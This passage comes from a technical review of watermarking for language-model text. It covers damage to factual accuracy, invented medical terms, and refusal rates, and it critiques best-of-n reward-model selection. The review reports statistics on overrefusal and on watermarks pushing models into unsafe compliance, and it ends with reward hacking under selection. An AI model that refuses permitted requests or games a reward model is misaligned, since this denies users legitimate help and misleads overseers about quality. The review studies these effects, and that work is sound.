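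The worst result came from EXP-edit when the model continued articles, where relevance, coherence and factual accuracy each fell by 34% to 37%. Averaged over all tasks and watermarks, relevance fell by 12.4%, coherence by 11.6% and factual accuracy by 11.1%. The paper concludes that factual quality often suffers more than coherence, but the averages support this only if relevance counts as factual quality.

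Hastuti and colleagues also used a program to find disease names that didn't appear in the human-written reference text. Watermarked texts contained 3.6 to 4.4 of them per 200 tokens. After a prompt about the decongestant pseudoephedrine, for example, the program found only that drug in the unwatermarked text, but found amphetamine, amitriptyline and sciatica, among others, in the KGW version. The paper doesn't give the average for unwatermarked text, and a model continuing an article will mention some diseases that the original author didn't, so these counts overstate the effect of watermarking. A better guide is the share of disease names whose meaning was far from anything in the reference. Compared with unwatermarked text, this share rose by only 0.6% under DiPmark, 1.8% under EXP-edit, 3.1% under KGW and 3.2% under SWEET.

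Rieff and colleagues consider that study unreliable. They say it left out the chat templates that instruction-tuned models expect, cut texts off at 25 tokens and had no paired unwatermarked baseline for hallucinations. The second objection conflicts with Hastuti and colleagues' report that most of their texts were around 200 tokens long. The third clearly applies to the count of new disease names. Hastuti and colleagues also compared the watermarks at default settings instead of matching their detection rates, which weakens the comparison. On the larger MedLlama-3 8B, the detector caught 62% of KGW answers to health questions but only 2% of EXP-edit answers.

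Rieff and colleagues compared watermarks at equal strength, using the weakest setting that reached 99% detection. Their text-only models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, writing out their reasoning first. Gemini 3 Flash then checked the reasoning but was not told which texts had a watermark. Its judgments matched a physician's well on invented terms (a kappa of 0.75) and less well on real terms used wrongly (0.42).

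For most models and watermarks, the share of correct final choices stayed within the normal range, but the reasoning was often worse. In Phi-4-14B, one of the two most affected models on these questions, the judge found 0.3 invented terms per 100 answers without a watermark. DiPmark added 0.1 to that rate, KGW 1.5 and SynthID 6.6. Under SynthID, the model's accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, but the share of answers that were correct but contained at least one flaw rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. In Lingshu-7B, a medical model that also reads images, SynthID added 39.2 invented terms per 100 answers on a separate set of questions.

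Some of the errors are easy to miss. One watermarked answer has "Streptococcus epidermidis" instead of *Staphylococcus epidermidis*, and another has "pentaprazole" instead of the drug pantoprazole. Others, such as "plutonium channels" for potassium channels, are absurd. A clinician who read only the final choice would not see any of these errors.

### Losses under watermarks that preserve the distribution

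A watermark that preserves the model's distribution should correct about as many answers as it makes wrong. Yet in Ye and colleagues' tests, DiPmark, Gumbel-Max and the SynthID-style scheme reduced accuracy in all three models at every detection rate. Unbiased Watermark, which also preserves the distribution, had 71 changes for the worse and 35 for the better. That is about 3.5 standard errors from an even split, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

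The 35 answers that changed from wrong to right show that Ye and colleagues included questions the unwatermarked model got wrong. Keeping only the questions it got right would have made any second run look worse.

Reusing one watermark key explains less about factual errors than it might about refusals. Refusals begin after the same template tokens in every chat, but the tokens just before a date or a name differ from passage to passage. Even with a single key, 1,000 questions would therefore use many different sets of noise, and gains and losses should roughly cancel out. Ye and colleagues don't report how many keys they used.

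How they set the strength is a more likely cause. They tuned every watermark to reach the target detection rates, but the Gumbel watermark has no bonus to increase. Its detection rate rises when answers become longer or more random, and they don't say what they changed. If they raised the temperature only for the watermarked answers, the temperature itself would cause more errors. They report using the same sampling settings for both versions, including a temperature of 0.7, but a note to the list of settings exempts experiments that vary the strength. For the SynthID-style scheme, they may have used more than two competitors per match, which would no longer preserve the distribution.

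GumbelSoft's loss rose from 8.3% at 90% detection to 18.2% at 98%, which also suggests that something else changed with strength. The obvious way to make this scheme easier to detect is to reduce its extra randomness. That would bring it closer to Gumbel-Max, so its loss should have fallen towards the Gumbel-Max figure.

Another possibility is that the watermarking software ignored some of the sampling settings. Ye and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens. Suppose a correct date has a probability of 95% at a temperature of 1 and a wrong date has the other 5%. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the correct date to 98.5%, and top-p then removes the wrong one, so the unwatermarked model never makes this mistake. A Gumbel program that drew from the original probabilities would give the wrong date 5% of the time. It would be distortion-free relative to the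 model at its original settings, but not relative to the unwatermarked model with the adjusted settings.

Something like this may have happened in Hastuti and colleagues' study. EXP-edit is meant to preserve the distribution, but it raised Meditron's perplexity from 9.7 to 26.6 when continuing articles and lowered BioMistral 7B's from 59.4 to 20.1 when writing summaries. Such large changes in both directions suggest that the watermarked and unwatermarked models were sampling differently. Hastuti and colleagues also remark that EXP-edit made the model behave almost like a different one.

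Rieff and colleagues' results are closer to what the theory predicts. With SynthID, quality matched the unwatermarked baseline up to a detection rate of 90% and worsened above it. Their worst SynthID results came from a stronger version that no longer preserves the distribution. Their answers were typically 250 to 450 words long, which gave the distribution-preserving version more text in which to build up a detectable signal. DiPmark did the least damage of their five watermarks, even at 99% detection. With the one key they used, it still raised the share of flawed but correct answers from Phi-4-14B by 3.6 percentage points. Only a test with other keys could show whether DiPmark or that particular key caused the increase.

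## Watermarks that spare the words carrying facts

One remedy for factual errors is to watermark only words that have acceptable substitutes. The software then has to identify those words as the model generates text. To do this, researchers have tried using the model's uncertainty, lists of synonyms, and facts extracted from a source text.

### Marking only uncertain tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected KGW to leave many facts unchanged even without added protection for factual words. If a model gives a name a very high probability, a moderate bonus will rarely change it. If the probability is spread over several continuations, they argued, the bonus is as likely to promote a true one as a false one. But the May 12 example showed that the effects can be unequal even when true and false continuations are equally likely to be promoted.

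Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, proposed SWEET, which spares predictable tokens explicitly. They designed it for computer code, where one wrong token can break a program. In one of their examples, the model should write "sum" after "return", but KGW puts "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green one, and the code fails. At each step, SWEET computes the entropy of the model's probabilities,

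H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

and adds the green bonus only if H is above a threshold. The detector recomputes H for each token, ignores the tokens below the threshold and calculates the usual z-score from the rest.

Ignoring predictable tokens can make the watermark easier to detect. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 140 of them predictable, and γ is 0.25. The bonus makes 30 of the 60 uncertain tokens green, and 35 of the predictable ones (25%) are green by chance. A KGW detector counts 65 green tokens out of 200, which gives z ≈ 2.4. A SWEET detector counts 30 out of 60, which gives z ≈ 4.5.

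On code, SWEET lowered accuracy less than KGW did. Lee and colleagues compared settings with an AUROC of at least 0.9, meaning that the detector scored a marked program above a human-written one at least 90% of the time. The StarCoder model solved 33.4% of the HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt without a watermark, 25.3% with KGW and 32.6% with SWEET. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, it solved 26.3% without a watermark, 8.6% with KGW and 18.8% with SWEET.

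In prose, SWEET's advantage is less reliable. In *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) gave KGW and SWEET the same bonus and had small models continue stories. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught 95.0% of KGW texts from Llama-3.2-1B but only 85.0% of SWEET texts. With Qwen3-0.6B, SWEET was slightly ahead. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) likewise found that dropping predictable tokens at detection helped only in some configurations, and never by more than 20%. One likely reason is that fairly predictable tokens still carry some signal under KGW. If 35% of the 140 predictable tokens in the example were green instead of 25%, the KGW detector would reach z ≈ 4.7, a higher score than SWEET's.

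If a developer raises SWEET's bonus to make up for weaker detection, SWEET applies the full bonus to any fact whose entropy is above the threshold. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 60% and four wrong ones have 10% each. The entropy is about 1.2, well above the threshold of 0.695 in the tests by Ye and colleagues, so SWEET marks this step. Averaged over green lists with γ = 0.25, the model's chance of choosing the correct token falls to 51% at δ = 2 and 40% at δ = 4. If H uses natural logarithms, SWEET does protect facts with only two candidate tokens, because their entropy can't exceed 0.693. This may not help much with numbers, which often have many plausible alternatives.

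Entropy also mixes uncertainty about a fact with uncertainty about its wording. A model may assign nearly all its probability to one date but still split it among "May 12", "12 May" and "the 12th". Hastuti and colleagues recommend that medical watermarks preserve predictable tokens, since these are often part of terms such as disease names. That would protect the terms a model predicts with high probability, but not the less predictable ones, where errors are most likely.

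SWEET's detector also has to run a language model to recover the entropies, and it usually doesn't know the user's prompt. Lee and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could replace the 13-billion-parameter one with little loss. Replacing the real prompts with generic ones lowered detection, though SWEET still beat KGW. Park and colleagues set the bonus according to grammar instead, weakening it where the preceding parts of speech make the next one predictable. Their detector needs only a part-of-speech tagger. But grammar is no better than entropy at identifying the words that carry facts. Many kinds of word can follow "on", so a date there could receive a strong bonus.

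### Keeping a synonym available

KGW's random split can put every suitable word on the red list. With γ = 0.25, both "ocean" and "sea" are red 56% of the time. *WatME* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by sorting interchangeable words into groups before generation. At each step, the program divides every group between the green and red lists, then divides the rest of the vocabulary so that the green list has its usual size. The detector rebuilds the same lists and counts green tokens as in KGW. At γ = 0.25, a two-word group's green share is half a word, so the group is guaranteed a green word only if the program rounds up.

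Chen and colleagues built one set of groups from dictionaries and another by asking Llama 2 for synonyms. They tested both versions on TruthfulQA with two 7-billion-parameter models, the unaligned Llama 2 and the aligned Vicuna v1.5. Each score below is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Watermark | Llama 2 score | Llama 2 AUROC | Vicuna score | Vicuna AUROC |
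|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | – | 81.9 | – |
| KGW | 48.2 | 0.84 | 64.8 | 0.74 |
| One fixed green list | 58.8 | 0.96 | 72.0 | 0.88 |
| Gumbel | 42.6 | 0.49 | 59.6 | 0.46 |
| WatME, dictionary | 61.1 | 0.88 | 76.9 | 0.79 |
| WatME, prompting | 50.4 | 0.87 | 67.9 | 0.74 |

The dictionary version recovered about a third of KGW's loss on Llama 2 and about 70% on Vicuna. It was also easier to detect than KGW, so a weaker signal doesn't explain the gain. Its lead over the scheme with one fixed green list is less convincing, because that scheme scored only slightly lower and was much easier to detect. A weaker fixed-list watermark might have matched WatME in both score and detectability.

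The Gumbel results are strange because the detector did no better than guessing, yet Llama 2 lost half its score. This watermark also raised perplexity on ordinary web text from 4.8 to 39.9. As with EXP-edit in the medical tests, the sampling settings probably differed from the unwatermarked model's. Both models are from 2023, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

WatME can't protect a date directly, because "21" is not a synonym for "12". It could still help by keeping the surrounding text closer to what the model would have written. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 2's accuracy was 11.2% without a watermark, 5.6% with KGW and 9.2% with the dictionary version of WatME. The prompting version reached only 5.8%, so the evidence for this indirect benefit is mixed.

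*Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeSeal, a newer method that adds the watermark after the model has finished its answer. One program finds names, times and other entities, which SafeSeal leaves unchanged, and another finds nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A small language model proposes synonyms for the words in the second group, and a keyed tournament like SynthID's chooses among them. Because the answer is already complete, a replacement can't lead the model into a later error.

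SafeSeal scored 0.963 with Llama 2 7B on a measure of how well the marked text preserved entities, compared with 0.704 for the best competitor. That competitor also edits finished text, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But a text can keep its entities and still change other facts. In a published example, SafeSeal changes a shop's offers on "home appliances" to "home accessories" and "Rose said" to "Rose agreed". Dang and colleagues present these changes as preserving the meaning, but the first may mislead a shopper looking for a refrigerator.

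The detector is a trained classifier, not a count of green words, so its false-positive rate depends on the text it is given. It caught 98.2% of watermarked Llama 2 texts but wrongly flagged about 7% of unwatermarked texts from Mistral.

### Using the facts in a source text

Ye and colleagues' interventions rely on a passage supplied with the prompt. Programs extract its names, dates, numbers and other facts, and the tokens in these facts form a protected set. The token intervention then changes how the watermark treats each candidate:

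- if the token is in the protected set, it keeps the model's original score
- if it is not, it receives whatever change the watermark would normally make

This formula protects individual tokens, not whole steps, so under KGW it can make the model less accurate than the ordinary watermark does. In the example of the meeting on May 12, suppose "12" leads "21" by 3 logits. If both numbers appear in the passage, neither receives a bonus, and the model is right 95.3% of the time, the same as without a watermark. If only "12" appears, it can't receive a bonus but "21" still can. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.25, accuracy then averages 89.7%, compared with 91.9% under ordinary KGW. The intervention could still work well in Ye and colleagues' tests because every passage contained at least three facts of the same type, so the likeliest wrong answers were often protected too. Their software may also switch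 the watermark off for the whole step, which would be safer than the published formula.

The attention intervention addresses errors that build up through earlier wording. Before the model turns its attention scores into weights, the software adds an amount λ to the score of every position that holds part of a fact:

new score = old score + λ

As with KGW's bonus on logits, this multiplies the odds by exp(λ). If the watermarked wording has reduced a fact's share of the attention from its usual 15% to 10%, a λ of about 0.46 restores it. Ye and colleagues calculate λ from how strongly marked the answer already is and how far along it is, using a formula they fitted to separate data.

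They applied both interventions to all six watermarks and readjusted the strength each time to restore the intended detection rate, so the reductions in error don't come from a weaker watermark. The table gives the results for KGW on Llama 3.1 8B at 90% detection. Δfact is the net share of answers that the watermark made wrong. The table also includes DoLa, the layer-comparing method mentioned earlier, and DeCoRe, which compares the model's predictions with those it makes when the attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt are disabled.

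| Setting | Δfact | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| KGW | 12.9% | 12.98 | 1.48 |
| KGW + DoLa | 9.6% | 2.84 | 1.40 |
| KGW + DeCoRe | 3.2% | 6.74 | 1.10 |
| KGW + token intervention | 2.4% | 6.20 | 1.47 |
| KGW + both interventions | 0.9% | 5.35 | 1.46 |

The token intervention removed about four-fifths of the loss, which suggests that most errors at this strength happened when the model chose the fact itself. Adding the attention intervention cut the loss further, from 2.4% to 0.9%, though a difference that size could be due to chance in a single test of 1,000 questions. But it reduced the loss for all six watermarks, all three models and all three detection rates, so it probably does help.

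DoLa slowed generation by about 5% and DeCoRe by about 26%, while the two interventions together slowed it by little more than 1%. Generation ran at about 1.5 tokens per second, which is very slow for a model of this size, so the relative slowdowns could differ in faster software.

DeCoRe nearly matched the token intervention without using information about which words the watermark had changed, so some of the improvement may have little to do with watermarks. Δfact compares the assisted, watermarked model with an unassisted, unwatermarked one. If extra attention to the passage would also have corrected some of the unwatermarked model's errors, 0.9% understates the damage that remains. Ye and colleagues could check this by applying the attention intervention to the unwatermarked model too.

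At 98% detection, KGW's loss fell from 22.3% to 8.7% with the token intervention and to 6.3% with both. Even the SynthID-style watermark still had a loss of 2.1%. In one example of why repair becomes harder, the strongly watermarked answer about a patient's blood sugar degenerated into words such as "glucrose" and "milligrm". With both interventions, the model gave the correct range of 145–162 mg/dL, then added "Specific value was not listed", although the passage listed the other readings the user wanted.

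### When there is no source text

A model that answers a history question from memory has no passage from which to build a protected set. A developer could still protect every number and known name, but the attention intervention would have no passage to direct attention to. Protection also doesn't correct mistakes in a passage. Both interventions require access to the generation process, so a model's provider can use them, but a customer who receives only finished text can't.

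The watermark is harder to detect when facts make up more of the answer. Suppose a watermark with γ = 0.25 makes 45% of marked tokens green. In a 200-token answer with every token marked, z is about 6.5. If half the tokens are protected and green only by chance, z falls to about 3.3. A detector that skipped the protected tokens would raise z to about 4.6, but Ye and colleagues don't say whether theirs does this. Finding those tokens exactly would require the original passage, which someone checking an essay or a news article is unlikely to have. The detector could instead search the answer for names, dates and numbers, but it might then skip some marked tokens and count some protected ones.

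Raising the bonus on the remaining words makes up for the lost signal, but it also pushes the text further from the model's usual wording. That wording affects later facts, so protecting more tokens eventually makes those facts less accurate. A short list of dosages may be a poor place for a watermark because it has few other words to carry the signal.

### Could a watermark spare refusals?

No published watermark seems to spare the wording of refusals the way Ye and colleagues' method spares words that carry facts. The closest work is *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains the watermark into the model. In its sample answers from OPT-1.3B, the watermarked model still refuses, but in different words. For example, "Sorry, but I cannot answer this question" becomes a statement that the question is too personal for publication. These few samples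 show that a watermark can reword a refusal without reversing it, but not how often this happens.

Copying the token intervention directly could lower the refusal rate more than KGW alone does. In the example of a model that refuses 90% of the time, KGW lowers the average refusal rate to 85%. If the software protected the refusal token but not "Sure", only "Sure" could receive a bonus, and the rate would fall to 81%. Protecting both would keep it at 90%, but a real model has many ways to begin a helpful answer, and the software would need to list them all.

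There is also no source text to determine whether a refusal is right, as there is for a fact. Whether "I cannot" is right depends on the request, and a rule that favoured it everywhere would increase overrefusal. The software should therefore not influence the choice between refusing and answering.

Switching the watermark off for the first ten tokens of every answer, as suggested earlier, would do this without a word list. In a 200-token answer, it would only lower a z-score of 4.9 to about 4.8. The model could still abandon a refusal after those ten tokens. A very short refusal would carry almost no watermark, but few people need to prove which model wrote one.

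SafeSeal adds the watermark after the model has finished its answer, which should protect the decision to refuse or comply more completely. The model has already made that decision by then, and replacing "help" with "assist" doesn't change it. However, replacing words could alter the answer's meaning, and the detector's error rates are less predictable. Verma and colleagues instead watermark every token and choose among several finished answers.

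## Choosing among several watermarked answers with a reward model

Verma and colleagues call their remedy Alignment Resampling. It keeps the watermark as it is and discards the worse answers afterwards. For a prompt x and a chosen number n:

1. The watermarked model writes n complete answers, y_1 to y_n.
2. A reward model gives each answer a score r_i = R(x, y_i).
3. The program returns the answer with the highest score.

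Researchers call this procedure best-of-n sampling when the answers are not watermarked. It requires no change to the prompt or the model's parameters. It differs from choosing the most fluent answer only in the score it uses.

The program watermarks every token of every candidate, so the chosen answer carries about as much signal as a single watermarked answer. Detection works as before and doesn't depend on how many answers the program rejected. Selection would weaken the signal only if the reward model tended to give higher scores to answers with fewer green tokens. This could happen, since the green bonus pulls the text away from the model's usual wording, but the effect should be small. If reward and z-score had a correlation of −0.2, choosing the best of four answers would lower an average z-score of 4.9 to about 4.7.

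### Getting different answers from the Gumbel watermark

KGW still draws each token at random, so four runs give four different answers. The standard Gumbel watermark gives the same answer to a prompt every time if the key is fixed, which would leave the reward model nothing to choose from. Verma and colleagues therefore use their modified sampler, even though it introduces distortion.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GumbelSoft*, had already published a more general version, which Verma and colleagues do not cite. It draws the next token from

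softmax((l + G)/τ)

where l is the vector of logits, G is the keyed noise and τ is an extra temperature. At τ = 1 this is the modified sampler, and as τ approaches 0 it becomes the standard Gumbel watermark. A developer can therefore choose something in between. At τ = 0.3, a 90% refusal rate would fall only to about 89% on average, compared with 82% at τ = 1.

Fu and colleagues compared this with two other ways to vary the answers. One skips the watermark at random for some tokens. The other shifts the keyed noise by a random number of positions, which amounts to using a different key for each answer. They ran Llama-2-7B-chat 50 times on each of 20 prompts and used Self-BLEU to measure how much the answers overlapped. A Self-BLEU of 1 means the answers are all identical. The table also gives the AUROC for texts of 100 tokens.

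| Method | Self-BLEU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gumbel noise | 1.000 | 0.908 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.3 | 0.745 | 0.911 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.5 | 0.680 | 0.912 |
| Skipping 20% of tokens | 0.762 | 0.867 |
| Shifts of up to 30 positions | 0.906 | 0.730 |
| Shifts of up to 100 positions | 0.751 | 0.670 |

Shifting the key made detection much worse because the detector has to try every shift. Alignment Resampling needs far fewer keys. With four keys, the detector could keep its overall false-positive rate at 1% by testing each key at 0.25%. For a 200-token text, that raises the threshold for the Gumbel score from about 234 to about 242. Lin and colleagues found that watermarked text looks much like unmarked text when the detector tries the wrong seed, so the extra keys shouldn't interfere with one another.

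Separate keys would also make the candidates less likely to share a mistake. With one key and a short hash, all the candidates start with the same green list or the same noise. The table shows how often all the candidates comply, averaged over keys, for the model that refuses 90% of the time, assuming its first token determines whether it refuses.

| Sampler | One answer | Two answers | Four answers |
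|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Standard Gumbel, one key | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Standard Gumbel, a new key for each answer | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| KGW, δ = 2, γ = 0.25, one key | 15% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Modified Gumbel, one key | 18% | 7.9% | 3.4% |

If the reward model always picks a refusal when there is one, these are also the final compliance rates. Standard Gumbel with separate keys does as well as the unwatermarked model, while the modified sampler still complies 3.4% of the time when there are four answers to choose from. But a fixed set of four keys gives the same four answers, and so the same final answer, whenever someone repeats the question. Picking four keys at random from a larger pool would restore some variety but make detection harder. Verma and colleagues do not report trying separate keys.

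### How much reward the best of n adds

Verma and colleagues also derive a minimum for the gain from choosing among n answers. Suppose that the rewards of watermarked answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that their mean is lower than the unwatermarked mean by ε, the loss from the watermark. Let M_n be the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of n watermarked answers then differs from one unwatermarked answer, on average, by

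gap = σ · M_n − ε

Selection makes up for the watermark once σ · M_n reaches ε. There is no simple formula for M_n at every n, so Verma and colleagues use a lower bound from Gautam Kamath, which *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) also states:

M_n ≥ √(ln n) / √(π ln 2)

Putting this into the gap gives their main theoretical result:

gap ≥ σ · √(ln n) / √(π ln 2) − ε

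The case n = 2 is easy to check. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. For two standard normal draws, the expected average is zero and the expected distance is 2/√π, so M_2 = 1/√π, or about 0.56. The bound equals M_2 here but falls further below M_n as n grows.

| n | Exact gain | Gain according to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 0.80σ |
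| 8 | 1.42σ | 0.98σ |
| 9 | 1.49σ | 1.00σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 1.78σ |

The value for 1,000 comes from a numerical integration by Grossmann. If a watermark costs one σ of reward, four answers are enough to make up for it, but a developer who relied on the bound would generate nine. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a better rule for planning:

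M_n ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

It is within about 0.01 of the exact value for 2, 4, 8 and 1,000 answers.

Verma and colleagues say that their bound is tight for large n, meaning that the true gain approaches it. The opposite is true. For any positive number δ,

exp(δ · M_n) ≤ E[exp(δ · max X_i)] ≤ Σ_i E[exp(δ · X_i)] = n · exp(δ²/2)

so M_n is at most (ln n)/δ + δ/2. This is smallest at δ = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks, gives an expansion for M_n in which the difference from this ceiling shrinks to zero. The true gain therefore grows as σ√(2 ln n), which is about 2.09 times the bound.

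The sign of ε is also wrong in the appendix, which defines ε as the watermarked mean minus the unwatermarked one. That difference is negative when the watermark lowers the reward, so subtracting it would turn the loss into a gain. The formula is correct if ε is the unwatermarked mean minus the watermarked one, as above.

Verma and colleagues report that rewards for Llama-3.1-8B followed the bound closely as n increased, at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0, and they treat this as support for their normal model. But the exact gains under that model are 29% higher than the bound at n = 4 and 46% higher at n = 8, so a close match to the bound suggests that real gains were smaller than the normal model predicts.

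One possible reason is that σ was too large. It should measure how much rewards vary among answers to the same prompt, but an estimate taken across many prompts would also include differences between easy and hard prompts, which don't help when choosing among answers to one prompt. Another is that rewards have a ceiling. If most answers score near the top and a few score much worse, with the shortfall following an exponential distribution, the gain from choosing among n answers is σ(1 − 1/n), or 0.50σ, 0.75σ and 0.88σ for 2, 4 and 8 answers. These values are fairly close to the bound.

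### Truthfulness, safety and overrefusal after selection

Verma and colleagues used the same reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the answers and to score the winners, so rising reward scores alone are weak evidence that the answers improved. Replacing ArmoRM with a random number generator would produce a similar curve, because the highest of four random numbers is, on average, higher than a single one. The tests that used a separate judge provide stronger evidence.

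GPT-4o-Mini scored truthfulness on TruthfulQA. When the reward model chose among four watermarked answers, all four main models scored at least as well as they had without a watermark. The paper's claims about two answers vary. According to the text, two are enough to surpass the unwatermarked score, but according to the chart's caption, selection recovers "much of" the loss, with more recovery at four. The safest summary is the one in the abstract, that two to four candidates "largely" restore performance.

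Selection also reduced unsafe answers to harmful prompts in all four models, often below the unwatermarked level. The largest reductions were in malware, illegal activity and economic harm. Overrefusals fell too, so selection did not simply favour refusals.

The results held up fairly well with a second reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Choosing among four answers again brought truthfulness to or above the unwatermarked level in every model, and both unsafe answers and overrefusals fell in most cases. The exception was Phi-3-Mini under KGW, where overrefusals were slightly worse. If KGW alone caused about 100 extra refusals, as seems likely, choosing with Skywork removed most but not all of them. This shortfall matters because Phi-3-Mini had the worst overrefusal problem of the models tested.

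ArmoRM was trained on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, two datasets that Verma and colleagues also used for testing. They took prompts only from the held-out parts, so ArmoRM was not trained on those examples, but it was trained on many similar ones. It may judge answers to less familiar requests less well.

For Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B, using a reward model to choose among four watermarked answers returned most categories of harm to their unwatermarked levels and brought some below them. Truthfulness recovered almost completely, but only Mistral-Small-24B had lost much of it, so the evidence for recovery in larger models comes mainly from that model.

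### Detection, variety and cost

Verma and colleagues tested detection on 1,024 prompts, with one answer and with the better of two.

| Model and watermark | Unmarked texts flagged | Marked texts missed, one answer | Marked texts missed, best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, KGW | 5.9% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gumbel | 5.9% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini, KGW | 10.1% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
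| Phi-3-Mini, Gumbel | 8.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, KGW | 6.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Gumbel | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The share of watermarked texts that the detector missed rose in some cases and fell in others, by at most 1.5 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Selection affects only watermarked text, so it can't change the share of unmarked texts that the detector flags.

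These false-positive rates are too high for many uses. If a university checked 1,000 essays that students had written themselves, detectors with these settings would wrongly flag 44 to 101 of them. The table doesn't show how many marked answers the detectors would catch at the usual false-positive rate of 1%, or how many they would catch when the reward model chooses among four answers. A reward model that slightly preferred weakly marked text would reduce detection more in both cases, although the earlier arithmetic suggests that the reduction would still be modest.

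Verma and colleagues checked whether selection makes a model's language more uniform by calculating the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. For Llama-3.1-8B, the better of two watermarked answers had a ratio about 3% higher than single watermarked answers under both the KGW and Gumbel watermarks. For Phi-3-Mini, the ratio was 4% lower under KGW and 6% lower under Gumbel.

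The ratio is a rather blunt measure because it falls as texts get longer. If the number of different words grows with the square root of total length, answers that were 12% longer would explain the whole 6% drop. The ratio also combines answers to many prompts, so a model could give everyone the same poem about autumn and still have a varied vocabulary overall. Verma and colleagues accept that selection reduces the variety of answers to a single prompt, but argue that users mostly experience variety across prompts. That seems right for factual questions, but less so for someone who asks for ten ideas and gets similar ones.

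The number of tokens the model generates grows in proportion to the number of answers. If the server has spare capacity, the delay grows less than this because the server can generate the answers in parallel and process the prompt only once. On a busy server, the extra answers take the place of other users' requests. Verma and colleagues report no timings.

They also describe scoring as taking a fixed amount of computation, whatever the length of the answer. But the reward model has to read the whole answer before it produces a score, so longer answers take more computation. Scoring is still much faster than writing the answer, since the model can read all the tokens at once. A greater inconvenience in a chatbot may be that users would have to wait for the full answer instead of watching it appear word by word, because the program can't choose a winner until every candidate is complete.

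### Does selection restore alignment?

Verma and colleagues use a reward model to choose the best of several watermarked answers, then compare it with a single unwatermarked answer. But best-of-n sampling also improves models that have no watermark, and they note that it often matches or outperforms more complex methods of alignment training. They don't report a fair test, which would use the same reward model to choose from the same number of unwatermarked answers.

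The paper's own assumptions suggest that selection would help both models equally. If rewards have the same spread with and without a watermark, the best of four unwatermarked answers also gains 1.03σ, so the watermarked model remains behind by ε, as it was with one answer each.

The changes in refusals also look more like a general improvement in behaviour than a reversal of the watermark's effects. Watermarking had reduced overrefusals in Qwen2-7B, so restoring the model's original behaviour would have increased them, but Verma and colleagues report that selection reduced overrefusals in all the tested models. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers with a watermark than without one, and after selection it still gave fewer than the unwatermarked model.

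Selection could narrow the gap if rewards have a ceiling. If most answers are close to the best possible and the watermark only makes bad ones more common, both models would nearly always produce a good answer given enough tries, and the difference would shrink towards zero. The refusal example follows the same pattern. Under KGW, compliance starts 5 percentage points above the unwatermarked rate, and the difference falls to 3.4 points with two answers and 0.8 with four. The relative difference grows, however, because four unwatermarked answers would all comply only once in 10,000 times. Whether the absolute or relative difference is the better measure depends on how much harm a single failure can do.

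Alignment Resampling can still be useful to a developer who has to watermark and may care mainly that the final product is as truthful and safe as it was before. The published results suggest that generating four answers can achieve this for these models. But a developer who already planned to generate four answers gets no additional gain to offset the watermark's effects, so "compensates for" describes the result more accurately than "restores".

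The control would take little extra work. The unwatermarked models would answer each of the same prompts four times, the existing reward models could choose among the answers, and the existing judges could evaluate the chosen ones.

### What the reward model adds

Selection moves a model's behaviour towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. For small n, there is a limit to how far it can go. Imagine ranking every possible answer to a prompt by reward, and let u be the probability that a random answer ranks below a given one. For a single answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n · u^(n−1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is then

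∫₀¹ n · u^(n−1) · ln(n · u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.19 for two answers, 0.64 for four and 1.20 for eight. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The calculation assumes a continuous range of answers with no ties, but a model that always gives the same answer produces only ties, and selection doesn't change it at all. In Alignment Resampling, the bound applies to the distance from the watermarked model, so it doesn't show whether selection brings the model closer to the original.

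Choosing among n answers can cause harm even when the divergence is low, because it can make a rare flaw up to n times as common. If 1% of answers contain a flaw that the reward model always scores highest, choosing from four answers returns a flawed one 3.9% of the time, and choosing from 100 does so 63% of the time.

More candidates can therefore make answers worse even as their reward keeps rising, a problem researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. If the flawed answers above were five standard deviations worse than average, and reward and true quality had a correlation of 0.5 for all other answers, average quality would peak at about five candidates and be lower with 18 than with one.

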